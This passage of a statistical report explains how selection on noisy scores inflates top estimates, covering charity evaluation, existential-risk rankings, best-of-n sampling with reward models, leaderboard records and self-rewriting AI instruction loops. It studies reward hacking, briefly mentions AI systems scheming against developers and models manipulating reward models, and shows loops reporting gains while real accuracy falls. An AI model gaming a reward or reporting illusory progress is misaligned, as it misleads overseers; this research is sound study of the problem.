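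GiveWell also makes one large correction directly. As titotal reports, it multiplies the experiment's result by a "replicability adjustment" of 0.13. If the prior mean is zero, this is the same as shrinkage with a reliability ratio of 0.13, which would be right if the experiment's error were typically about 2.6 times as large as the true effects of such programmes. According to titotal, adding a separate correction for the optimizer's curse would be a mistake because the factor already allows for a lucky trial.

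The blogger titotal objects that GiveWell still seems to judge each programme in isolation. If two programmes receive equal scrutiny and one remains far more uncertain, GiveWell may treat their estimates as equally reliable, which would favour the uncertain one, as in the simulation with grounded and speculative programmes. The blogger is not sure that GiveWell works this way.

An evaluator who shrinks every estimate by the right amount can judge programmes one at a time and ignore how many others there were, as with the drug compounds. But GiveWell may shrink some estimates properly and others too little, because an analyst is more likely to think of a discount for a famous, disputed experiment than for a doubtful assumption in the middle of a spreadsheet. titotal approves of GiveWell's fund for top charities because it includes only programmes backed by many randomized trials, which leaves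 much smaller differences in uncertainty between them.

### Are estimates of extinction risk 50,000 times too high?

Estimates of existential risk, which here means the chance that some threat kills all of humanity, have no trials behind them at all. titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, modelled someone who ranks such threats. The simulation has three steps:

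1. It draws the true probabilities of 100 threats from a power law that starts at 1 in 10 million. Only a tenth of threats are more than ten times as likely as that minimum, and only a hundredth are more than 100 times as likely.
2. It multiplies each probability by a random error. About 68 percent of estimates fall within a factor of 100 of the truth. Any estimate above 100 percent becomes 100 percent.
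3. It picks the threat with the highest estimate.

Over several thousand runs, the top threat typically appeared to have about a 1 in 100 chance of ending humanity, when the true chance was around 1 in a million. The median overestimate was a factor of 60,000.

The report's earlier formula gives nearly the same answer when applied in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The true values have a standard deviation of 0.43 orders of magnitude and the errors have a standard deviation of 2, so the reliability ratio is 0.045. With 100 threats, the illusory part of the lead is 4.9 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 80,000.

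titotal based the error size on surveys in which experts disagreed enormously. titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, describes one that asked AI experts about the chance of extinction within five years. Their answers ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. The power law has weaker support. The sizes of earthquakes, wars and terrorist attacks roughly follow one, but as titotal admits, those are differences within one type of danger, and the model needs the differences between types.

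The top estimate was too high by a factor of about 1,000 with ten threats and a million with 1,000 threats. Each order of magnitude added to or removed from the typical error changed that factor roughly a hundredfold. When the evaluator underestimated threats by a factor of 1,000 on average, the top estimate was still about ten times too high. titotal could eliminate the overestimate only by changing several settings at once or changing one much more.

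In another version, half of the threats had typical errors of one order of magnitude and half had typical errors of two orders of magnitude. The top threat from the more uncertain half looked 175 times as dangerous as the top threat from the other half, but was actually a quarter as dangerous. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord estimated that the risk of extinction from AI was about 100 times that from nuclear war. titotal argues that Ord could keep both estimates and still reasonably conclude that nuclear war is the greater threat, if he thought the AI estimate was much less certain.

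According to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, Ord meant his figures to show only the right order of magnitude. If he succeeded, his errors are far smaller than titotal's model assumes. With errors of half an order of magnitude, the same model gives about a fourfold overestimate.

### Whether the model assumes its conclusion

The commenter Jack_S replied to titotal that the model leaves almost no room for serious threats. The model's settings support this, because each threat has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of having a true probability of 1 percent or more. Only about one list in 1,000 would contain such a threat, so the evaluator's top estimate is almost certain to be far too high.

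The result depends heavily on the assumed distribution of true probabilities. Suppose that one of the 100 threats has a true probability of 10 percent and the rest stay the same. That threat would get the highest estimate about 57 percent of the time, and because estimates stop at 100 percent, its estimate could be at most ten times too high. The median overestimate would fall from a factor of tens of thousands to a factor of ten. This version assumes that a serious threat exists, while the original assumes that none does, so the model can't be used to determine which is true.

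Another commenter, dan.pandori, thought that titotal had made the true risks too similar and the errors too large. titotal responded with a run where the true risks differed by seven orders of magnitude and the errors were smaller, and the median overestimate was still above 100. dan.pandori also noted that an average of many people's estimates is less noisy than one person's. Averaging the orders of magnitude of five independent estimates would cut titotal's original overestimate to well under 100, but it would not remove errors the five people shared.

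titotal suggests that a small, close-knit community overestimated the risk from AI early on and passed the mistake to others. In 1999, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, had named a war fought with nanotechnology as the top threat. Jack_S argues instead that several people identified the danger from AI independently, often before anyone ranked or quantified it, and that experts with quite different backgrounds later accepted the arguments on their merits. He also cites evidence that the model leaves out, such as AI systems' hacking abilities and signs that some of them scheme against their developers.

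Later evidence can correct a ranking, much as a replication does. But people look hardest for evidence about the threat they already fear, and it is easier to demonstrate that an AI system can hack or deceive than to show how often such abilities would lead to extinction. Because current AI risk estimates take later evidence into account, titotal's factor of 50,000 describes them poorly, but that evidence doesn't show that the estimates are accurate to within a factor of ten.

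### What forecasts and outcomes could settle

For charities, the missing evidence could at least be collected. An evaluator could record its estimates for many programmes, then measure the results of some that it recommended and some that it rejected. If the recommended programmes did worse than estimated and the rejected ones did better, selection would be a likely cause. The records would also supply the spread of true values and errors that the formula needs. Defenders of explicit priors would have to show that their adjusted estimates came closer to the results than the raw ones, and Smith would have to show that expert surveys or agreement between models came closer still.

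For extinction risks, titotal proposes asking a research group to rank risks in a similar field where the true probabilities are known. Forecasters could also rank rare events that will either happen or not within a few years. Suppose they give the top-ranked event in each of 300 unrelated lists a 1 percent chance, and none of the 300 happens. If the forecasts were right, there would be only a 5 percent chance of that result, so 1 percent was probably too high. But the result couldn't show whether the forecasts were ten times too high or 50,000 times too high, since none of the events would usually happen in either case.

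Such a test would measure how much selection inflates the top forecast on questions whose answers are known. Applying the result to extinction would still require assuming that people make errors of a similar size there, where they have never had feedback. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that forecasts of extinction from AI are far too unreliable to be useful to governments. Discussion may not make them much more reliable. In a forecasting tournament that titotal cites, participants were paid for persuasive arguments about such risks, and few changed their minds.

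## Experiments that pick the best of many AI answers with a reward model

A researcher can use an AI model to generate thousands of answers to one question, score them all, and check the true value of the rejected answers as well as the winner. A company choosing between projects can rarely do this. In such experiments the winning answer is usually overrated, as expected from the arithmetic. But in many of them, the true value of the chosen answer also starts to fall once the number of answers passes a certain point, and independent, normally distributed noise can't explain that decline.

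### Reward models and best-of-n sampling

A *reward model* is an AI model that scores another model's answers, usually as a stand-in for human judgment. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how developers usually train one. They show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. In one public dataset, for example, the question was who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that its information might be out of date, and the person preferred that answer. Training then adjusts the scores to match many such choices, on the assumption that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability

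1/(1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B))),

where s_A and s_B are the scores. A lead of one point means that people should prefer A 73 percent of the time, and a lead of two points means 88 percent. Only differences between scores matter, so the zero point is arbitrary.

In *best-of-n sampling*, a model writes n answers to a question and the user keeps the one with the highest reward-model score. This is the cleanest test in AI of selection on a noisy score, because the experimenter knows n and the model doesn't change, so the answers are independent draws from one distribution. The main alternative, training the model to get higher scores, changes that distribution during training.

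A reward model normally gives the same answer the same score every time, so its error on that answer is also fixed. The error acts like noise only because the answers vary at random. Scoring the winner again with the same reward model would not correct the overestimate.

### How strongly best-of-n selects

Researchers usually measure the strength of selection by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which describes how far the chosen answers differ from ordinary ones. Suppose a fraction u of all answers score below a particular answer. That answer is n·u^(n−1) times as common among winners as among answers in general, by the same reasoning as for winning scores earlier. KL is the average logarithm of this ratio among the winners. The average of ln u among winners is −1/n, so

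KL = ln n + (n − 1)(−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 16, this is 2.773 − 0.938 = 1.835. For n = 1,000, it is 6.908 − 0.999 = 5.909. By this measure, generating over 60 times as many answers makes selection only about three times as strong.

The square root of KL, d, is often more convenient. If scores are normally distributed, the expected top score is almost proportional to d, as a comparison with the expected maximum κ_n shows:

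| Answers, n | KL | d | κ_n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 3.24 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 4.28 |

κ_n is about 1.3 times d in every row. With independent normal errors, a graph of the winner's proxy score against d should therefore be nearly a straight line. Its true value should follow another nearly straight line, less steep by the reliability ratio r.

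### The gold-model experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran the founding experiment at OpenAI and reported it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Paying people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and treated its scores as the true values. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90 percent of these comparisons.

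A GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters then wrote answers to a wide range of instructions. The researchers picked the best of n answers by proxy score and looked up the winner's gold score. As n grew, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The gold score closely followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where R is the winner's lead over an average answer, and α and β are constants for each proxy. The researchers chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions on a new run with up to 60,000 answers, where it held up.

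The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain has disappeared at twice that distance. Doubling d means quadrupling KL, which takes a very large increase in n. A gain that peaks at 16 answers disappears at about 4,200, and one that peaks at 1,000 disappears at about 50 billion.

Gao and colleagues interpreted the two constants using Manheim and Garrabrant's four kinds of Goodhart effect. The proxy score rises roughly linearly with d, and they took the difference between its slope and α as a measure of regressional Goodhart. They attributed β mostly to extremal Goodhart, in which the proxy stops tracking the goal in unusual cases. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model might prefer answers that are far too long.

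The gap in slopes is weaker evidence than the fall in the gold score. Causal Goodhart would also widen the gap, for example if longer answers tended to be better in the training data but choosing longer answers didn't improve quality. The researchers also had to rescale the proxies to make their scores comparable, and a different scale would give a different gap. They couldn't find a formula that fitted the proxy scores well. None of this affects the fall in the gold score, which doesn't depend on the proxy's scale.

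Larger proxies had a smaller β, so selection could be stronger before the gold score began to fall. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Using a model five times as large to write the answers raised the gold score but barely changed the gap between the proxy and gold scores, or the KL at which the gold score peaked. This suggests that the problem lay mainly in the reward model.

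Gao and colleagues also trained the answer-writing model to get higher proxy scores, and the model's gold score again rose and then fell. The training used much more KL than best-of-n, so KL is a poor way to compare the two methods. A model can change its answers in ways that affect neither score, which increases KL without adding any selection.

The experiment leaves out the mistakes people make when judging answers, because the gold model's scores are correct by definition. Gao and colleagues also assumed that their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately. That assumption was reasonable for GPT-3 models in 2022, but it may not hold for the far stronger models of late 2026.

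### Why independent normal noise can't cause the fall

If true values and errors are independent and normal, the regression formula implies that choosing a higher proxy score never lowers the expected true value. Gao and colleagues concluded that the fall in true value must come from errors with some other distribution or from another kind of Goodhart effect.

This conclusion holds even if the true values aren't normal. For independent normal errors, differentiating Tweedie's formula gives the slope of expected true value against score:

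(variance of true values among options with that score) / σ_X².

A variance can't be negative, so the line never slopes downward. Generating more answers raises the winner's score, so it can't lower the winner's expected true value. An unusual mix of good and bad answers could make the gains very small, but only the reward model's errors can make the expected true value fall.

Picking from more answers lowers the average true value only if answers with very high scores are worse, on average, than answers with somewhat lower scores. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a made-up reward in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. True value peaks at 1 for answers at about the 92nd percentile of proxy score and drops to 0 at the top. The highest-scoring of n answers has an average percentile of n/(n + 1), so picking from about 12 answers gives an average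 percentile near the peak. The average true value is 0.19 for a single answer, 0.68 for the best of 12, 0.27 for the best of 100 and 0.03 for the best of 1,000.

They call such a fall *reward hacking*, a common AI term for getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure, and connect it to the winner's curse. They also state a theorem that the true value can change direction at most once as n grows, so it could always rise, always fall, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

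The theorem is too strong as stated. Suppose an answer is correct only if its score lies between the 80th and 95th percentiles or in the top 0.001 percent. The highest-scoring answer's chance of being correct rises to about 50 percent with nine answers, drops below 1 percent with 100, and approaches 100 percent with a million. True value can peak only once as n grows if average true value rises and then falls as the score increases. But seeing true value fall doesn't show that this condition holds, so more answers might still eventually help.

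### When wrong answers have more variable scores

Errors that are normal and average zero can still make the chosen answer worse as the number of answers grows, provided their size depends on the true value. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study questions where each answer is either right or wrong. Best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring right answer scores above the highest-scoring wrong one. The group with the higher average score has the advantage when there are few answers, but the advantage shifts to the group with more variable scores when there are many, because that group produces more extreme scores.

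Suppose half of a model's answers are right. Right answers have an average score of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, while wrong answers have an average of 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the errors average zero in both groups. The winner's chance of being right is then:

| Answers, n | Chance that the winner is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 61% |
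| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 63% |
| 100 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 21% |

An answer that scores 1.8 is right 69 percent of the time, but one that scores 5 is right only 12 percent. As with the grounded and speculative charities, a very high score is evidence that the score is unreliable, and here it is also evidence that the answer is wrong.

Yano and colleagues estimate the number of answers at which the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one as

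n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)),

where μ is the average score, σ is the standard deviation, and the subscripts stand for correct and wrong. In the example, n* is about 7, close to the actual peak. If the scores of right and wrong answers are equally variable, no such point exists, and accuracy keeps rising toward 100 percent.

Even then, a reward model is much less useful than a perfect checker. With a perfect checker, the chance of failure shrinks exponentially with n, because one right answer among the n is enough. With a reward model whose scores are normally distributed, that chance shrinks more slowly, roughly as a power of n. The researchers report that scores from real reward models were consistent with their theory.

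### When the errors are in rare answers

A reward model can be accurate on nearly every answer and still fail under strong selection. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is worthless but gets the highest possible score, while the reward model scores all the others accurately. Best-of-100 picks a worthless answer about 10 percent of the time, best-of-1,000 about 63 percent of the time, and best-of-10,000 almost always.

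Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derive a limit on how bad this can get. If true values lie between 0 and 1, the average shortfall compared with a good alternative model is, up to constants and a logarithm, at most

C/n + √n·ε.

ε is the typical size (root mean square) of the error on ordinary answers, and C is larger when the alternative model's answers are rarer in the original model's output. The first term shrinks as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include a good answer. The second term grows because best-of-n can make any answer up to n times as common. The average squared error can therefore grow by a factor of up to n, and the typical error by a factor of up to √n.

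For n = 1,000, this allows the typical error to grow 32-fold. If the errors are normal, the average overestimate is at most 3.7 times the typical error, by the √(2 ln n) bound. Huang and colleagues prove that the worst case can occur, but it requires large errors to be concentrated in rare answers. The two terms balance when n is proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3), so a reward model with one-eighth the error can safely be used with about four times as many answers.

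Huang and colleagues also prove that best-of-n can do worse than a more cautious method even with the best choice of n. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that this follows from how they measure success. Doubling every score would change the reward model's squared error but not which answer wins. Sriraman and Block instead measure how often the reward model ranks a pair of ordinary answers correctly, and how often the chosen answer beats an ordinary one. They prove that, by these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is as good as any method can be.

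They agree that making n too large still does harm. If the worthless answers in the example above are also the worst ones, the reward model ranks 99.8 percent of pairs correctly, but best-of-1,000 still picks a worthless answer most of the time. High accuracy on ordinary pairs therefore doesn't show how many answers someone can safely compare.

### Later experiments with language models

Huang and colleagues generated about 20,000 answers to each question and compared four reward models. They didn't need a gold model because the questions had known answers. The table gives the change in accuracy from a single answer to the highest-scoring of 8,192, as a percentage of the original accuracy. GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic problems, and MATH is a harder set. The models Phi-3-Mini and Mistral-7B generated the answers.

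| Reward model (parameters) | Phi-3-Mini on GSM8K | Mistral-7B on GSM8K | Mistral-7B on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −6% | −12% | −20% |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4% | +22% | +47% |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12% | +58% | +133% |
| ARMO-RM (8 billion) | +13% | +64% | +102% |

Only the reward model changes within each column, so it determines whether selection helps or hurts. Where accuracy improved with 8,192 answers, it may still have peaked at a smaller number, but in some combinations it kept rising up to 8,192.

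In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used the weakest of these reward models, OASST, with a different model writing the answers. They compared the highest accuracy for any number of answers with the accuracy for 512.

| Questions | Peak accuracy | Accuracy with 512 answers |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% |

BigBench-Hard is a varied set of reasoning tasks. Picking the peak in hindsight exaggerates the drop a little, but chance can't account for a fall from 17.3 to 1.7 percent. The two studies aren't fully independent, because Adam Block worked on both and both used OASST.

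Khalaf and colleagues also used the gold-model method, with 12,600 stored answers to each of 800 questions. They trained small proxy models on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons. In half of the cases, they randomly reversed a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement between people. The true value sometimes rose and then fell even without reversed comparisons, but the pattern was clearer with them. For some proxies the true value fell from the start, and for a few it was flat or falling at first and rose later.

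The reversed comparisons were chosen at random, independently of the answers, but the reward model learned from all of them together. Its mistakes can therefore follow patterns in the answers, and best-of-n can select for those patterns.

### Robot movements

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, themselves chose the errors. They studied a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. At each step, the model proposed up to 75 short movements, and a physics simulator predicted the result of each and scored it for safety and progress. The simulated robot then carried out the highest-scoring movement.

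The researchers gave the scoring simulator one of three faults: independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres added to the predicted position of each object, a robot arm that responded too weakly, or one that responded too strongly. They tested 60 tasks, ten times for each setting.

| | Safe completions | Attempts with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| One movement, no selection | 43.8% | 10.3% |
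| Best of 75, average of the three faults | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| Best of 75, no fault | 49.8% | 4.5% |

Selection helped slightly overall despite the faults, but it made results worse on some tasks. With position noise, the robot handed over a can of soda in 50 percent of attempts when it had five candidate movements, but in only 10 percent when it had 75. In tasks near people, when the arm responded too strongly, safe completions fell from 82 percent with 30 candidates to 70 percent with 75. Chance probably exaggerated these drops, because Khattar and colleagues picked tasks that showed the problem, and the soda result comes from only ten attempts at each setting.

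They found clearer evidence by looking at individual decisions. For the same saved moments from the runs with position noise, they allowed only movements that the simulator predicted to be safe and picked the one with the most progress. This rule chose an unsafe movement 95 times with five candidates and 161 times with 75.

The noise in the positions was independent and normal, but the resulting errors in the scores were not. Noise can hide a real collision, so unsafe movements tend to get safety scores that are too high. It can also add a false collision, so safe movements tend to get scores that are too low. Even without a fault, the score was an imperfect proxy because it covered only the next five control steps.

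### Testing whether the errors are independent noise

If the errors were independent, normal and equally large, any rule that sometimes passed over the top score would do worse on average than always picking it. All the main remedies for the fall sometimes pass over the top score, so trying them also tests what kind of errors reward models make.

Huang and colleagues limited how far the chosen answers could differ from ordinary ones. For Mistral-7B on GSM8K with the weak OASST reward model, this turned a 12 percent loss into a 4 percent gain. With ARMO-RM, it reduced the gain from 64 percent to 53 percent. OASST's errors therefore can't be independent normal noise, while ARMO-RM's were at least close enough to it that simply picking the top-scoring answer worked better.

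Yu and colleagues trained a small network to predict how the reward model would represent ordinary answers internally. They treated a large prediction error as a sign that an answer was unusual and lowered its score accordingly. With 512 answers to choose from, this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 71.5 to 81.1 percent. Ignoring the reward score and picking the most ordinary answer reached 80.3 percent on GSM8K and raised accuracy on BigBench-Hard from 1.7 to 22.1 percent. These results fit the idea that the reward model's worst errors are on unusual answers, but they don't prove it, because ordinary answers may also be right more often for reasons unrelated to the reward model.

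In *soft best-of-n*, the user picks one of n answers at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be chosen. Khalaf and colleagues found that this could keep the true value near its peak as n grew, although they needed some true values to decide how strongly to favour high scores. When they reversed the scores of the top 5 percent of 60,000 answers, soft best-of-n did about 10 percent better than ordinary best-of-n when n was roughly 50 or more.

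With the robots, soft selection raised safe completions from 48.7 to 53.0 percent when the arm responded too weakly and from 47.8 to 52.2 percent when it responded too strongly. With position noise, it raised them only from 44.5 to 45.8 percent, which could easily be chance. This is the expected pattern if position noise came closest to independent error. But Khattar and colleagues tried four degrees of softness, and these were among the best results, so the gains are probably overestimates. Soft selection's 53.0 percent also exceeds the 49.8 percent from ordinary selection with a faultless simulator, so either luck or something other than the simulator's faults must have contributed.

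Independent noise can explain why the proxy score climbs faster than the true value, as in the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves. It is also compatible with the steady gains from the stronger reward models. Unless it has heavy tails, it can't explain the later fall in the gold score or the losses with OASST in two studies. Those could also come from errors that depend on the answer, and the shape of the curve alone doesn't show which cause is responsible.

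Steady gains don't prove that the errors are independent, because the fall may begin beyond the largest n tested. In the example with right and wrong answers, reducing the standard deviation of the wrong answers' scores from 1.5 to 1.25 moves the crossover from about 7 answers to about 3,000. Reducing it to 1.1 moves the crossover beyond any number of answers anyone could generate, so in practice best-of-n would keep improving even though the errors still depended on whether the answer was right.

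## Overestimates in AI leaderboards, self-improvement loops and value learning

Benchmark scores contain a simpler kind of error than reward model scores, whose errors can follow patterns in the answers being scored. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, and an AI model that solves 79 percent of them might solve 77 or 81 percent of another set of the same kind. A buyer who picks the top model on a leaderboard, or an AI system that picks the top-scoring version of itself, is therefore selecting partly for a chance fit with the tasks.

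### Top scores on public leaderboards

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much selection adds to the top score on 14 benchmarks. (SOTA, short for "state of the art", is the field's term for a record.) One of the benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 programming problems from 12 software projects. In late February 2026, its leaderboard ranked 173 entries, with two tied for first at 79.2 percent. Xu and colleagues estimated that selection accounted for 0.9 points of that score.

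The figure would have been much higher if the entries had been equally good and their errors independent. A score of 79.2 percent on 500 tasks has a standard error of 1.8 points, and the largest of 173 independent errors of this kind averages about 2.7 standard errors, or nearly 5 points. But the entries differ in ability, and they share part of their errors because they all attempt the same tasks.

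| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score (%) | Estimated inflation (points) | Entries in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8 | 0.09 | 2 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.2 | 0.18 | 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2 | 0.90 | 13 |
| Tau2 Retail | 114 | 7 | 84.2 | 2.20 | 5 |
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8 | 3.86 | 19 |

(The top tier contains the entries that the benchmark can't clearly separate from the leader.)

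Small tests leave the most room for luck, but the gaps between scores matter too. The two Tau2 benchmarks, which simulate customer service, have the same number of tasks and entries. On the telecom test, the leader was so far ahead that its first place was very unlikely to be luck, while on the retail test, five of the seven models scored too close together to tell apart.

In 2025 the record on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times. The median increase was 0.8 points, or four tasks, and seven of the increases were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues advise developers to claim a record only if their lead is larger than the inflation. That is a sensible standard for claiming that one model is better than another, but the seven smaller increases could still reflect real progress. The earlier records were inflated too, so much of the inflation cancels out between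 one record and the next. The 13 increases must add up to at least 5.6 points, and luck with the tasks can explain only about one point of that.

### Estimating the inflation from the leaderboard itself

Xu and colleagues used a form of the bootstrap, a method that treats the available data as if they were the whole population and draws new samples from them. For SWE-bench Verified it has four steps:

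1. Draw 268 of the 500 tasks at random, allowing repeats.
2. Rank all the entries on those 268 tasks and record the winner's score.
3. Subtract the same entry's score on all 500 tasks.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times, average the differences and multiply by √(268/500), or 0.73.

The third step gives the winner's error because the score on all 500 tasks stands in for the true value. The multiplication is needed because a score on 268 tasks is noisier than one on 500.

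An ordinary bootstrap would draw 500 tasks each time. If two entries are equally good, one will be slightly ahead on the real leaderboard by luck, and the bootstrap treats that lead as a true difference. It therefore underestimates how often an entry wins because of noise. Smaller samples are noisier, so these accidental leads matter less.

To check the correction, Xu and colleagues randomly split each benchmark's tasks in half 200 times, each time picking the winner on one half and scoring it on the other. The average gap between the winner's two scores was 2.38 points, and the correction reduced it to 0.73. These gaps are larger than the inflation on the full benchmarks because each half has fewer tasks. In simulations modelled on SWE-bench Verified, where the true scores were known, the correction cut the winner's average inflation from 1.41 points to 0.21.

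The method can also correct too much. In a simulated contest between two models with true scores of 50 and 60 percent, the better one almost always won and the real inflation was less than 0.01 points, but the method subtracted 0.18. For SWE-bench Verified, versions of the calculation that handled the mix of software projects differently gave 1.1 to 1.2 points instead of 0.9.

### Variants that never reach the leaderboard

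The bootstrap can only use entries that appear on the leaderboard, but a company may privately test many variants of a model and submit the best one. Meta did this with 27 variants of Llama 4 before one release, according to a 2025 paper by Shivalika Singh and colleagues (cited in Yang and Chen, 2026, *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*).

The best of 27 equally good variants with independent errors would score 2.0 standard errors too high on average. But variants of one model tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, and only the part of each error that the variants don't share inflates the best score. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.56, the best score is too high by an average of 2.0 × √(1 − 0.56), or 1.3 standard errors. With a correlation of 0.9, it is too high by 0.6 standard errors.

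Outsiders usually know neither the number of variants nor the correlation. Yang and Chen therefore calculate, for each possible correlation, the largest number of hidden variants at which a published lead would still be good evidence. For example, a lead might hold up with as many as 17 variants if every pair had a correlation of at least 0.56. This limit is not an estimate of how many variants the company tested.

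Even someone with access to all the variants would have trouble choosing the right correlation. In one family of models that Yang and Chen trained, the correlation was 0.90 across all questions but 0.46 for an overall score that gave two benchmarks equal weight. The smaller benchmark had under a tenth of the questions but produced 91 percent of the overall score's sampling variance, and the models' errors on it were less alike. When Yang and Chen treated each subject in the larger benchmark as a block that could vary as a whole, the overall score's correlation rose to 0.92.

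They applied the method to 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different providers on the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 pairs, the higher-ranked model's lead was not statistically significant even without any hidden variants, so hidden selection could change the verdict on only the other three. The first-place model's lead was significant, but with 27 hidden variants it would remain so only if the variants' correlation was at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for uncertainty in the other inputs.

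### AI systems that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang tested their model of self-improving AI systems by running loops in which Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions. The language models sorted questions into 50 types (the TREC dataset), sorted bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and solved arithmetic problems (GSM8K).

Each loop started from a one-sentence instruction such as "Classify the question." In every round, the model received its current instruction and four of its mistakes, and wrote four new versions. The loop scored them all on the same test items and adopted the best one if it beat the current instruction. Hu and Tang also measured accuracy on 600 items that the loop never used. They wrote down their hypotheses and design in advance, then ran each configuration eight times.

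With 16 test items, the final instruction's test score was 13 to 20 points above its held-out accuracy, depending on the model and task. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. A larger test also led to better instructions on TREC, where the smaller model's real gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points. On arithmetic, the gains were small at every test size.

After the first round, most proposed rewrites made the instruction worse. Hu and Tang checked every proposal on held-out items in exploratory runs. On TREC, at least 75 percent of the first rewrites were improvements. In later rounds, 4 to 39 percent of rewrites across the tasks improved on the current instruction, and the average change was a loss of 0.2 to 13.5 points.

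The problem is not limited to these simple loops. GEPA is a published tool that improves a program's instructions by having a language model reflect on its failures. Hu and Tang ran it with 16 test items:

| Task | Gain by GEPA's own test score | Gain on held-out items |
|---|---|---|
| TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 |

(Gains are in percentage points, after 1,000 evaluations.)

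When GEPA searched for longer on TREC, the gap between reported and real gain grew from about 20 points to 26.5, but the real gain did not grow. With 256 test items, the two gains differed by at most 3 points after 1,000 evaluations. Hu and Tang say their figures concern the scores GEPA uses to choose between programs, not its published results, which come from separate tests.

### Reported gains and real losses

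A self-improvement loop can report one improvement after another while its accuracy falls. Suppose a loop tests four rewrites of its current instruction each round and adopts the best one if it scores higher than the current instruction. Every rewrite is actually 2 points worse, and each measured difference has an independent error with a standard deviation of 8 points, roughly what a 16-item test might give. The best rewrite then appears to be an improvement 87 percent of the time, and the average reported gain in those cases is 7.5 points. After five rounds on fresh test items, the reported gains add up to about 33 points on average, but the true accuracy has dropped by about 9.

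Hu and Tang prove that this downward drift happens if all proposals are equally harmful and the loop draws new test items each round. Someone who logged only the accepted gains would miss the drift, but also recording the current instruction's score on each new set of items would show the scores falling.

If the loop reuses the same items, as most systems do, its score can never go down, because it only accepts changes that raise it. But after a lucky score, later rewrites have to beat an inflated number, and many won't have the same luck. The loop may then stop accepting harmful changes, though it may also reject some good ones.

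The experiments show false progress more clearly than real decline. On Banking77, 16-item loops raised their test scores by 12.5 points on average, while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points, a drop that could easily be chance. An earlier run had suggested a larger loss, which did not replicate. When a newer model started from an instruction that was already good, the reported gains from 16-item loops were 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, but the real changes were −2.2 and 0.0.

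### Why stricter acceptance rules did not help

A loop that knows its proposals are usually harmful should demand more than a slightly higher score. In Hu and Tang's model with independent errors, the best rule for a single decision is to accept a change only if its measured gain exceeds

−μ·e²/s²,

where μ is the average true effect of a proposal, s is the standard deviation of the true effects and e is that of the errors. If proposals lose 2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and the errors have a standard deviation of 8, the loop should require a measured gain of at least 5.1 points.

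Hu and Tang tested a version of this rule, using earlier runs to estimate μ and s. With 16 items, its final score, averaged over all the tasks, was 2.1 points lower than that of the simple rule of accepting any higher score. Another rule, which picked the best rewrite on half the items and accepted it only if it also won on the other half, finished 1.6 points below the simple rule. Both differences could be due to chance, but neither is evidence that the stricter rules helped.

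A third rule required a statistically significant improvement, and it lowered TREC scores by 7.4 and 12.3 points for the two model sizes. With 16 items, a rewrite must correct at least five mistakes to pass that test, or at least seven if it introduces a new one. The rule therefore blocks many of the early rewrites that bring most of the benefit. When each decision was judged separately on fresh items, the stricter rules did better, mainly by accepting fewer changes. In a full run, the simple rule may already be cautious enough, because a rewrite has to beat the current instruction's lucky score.

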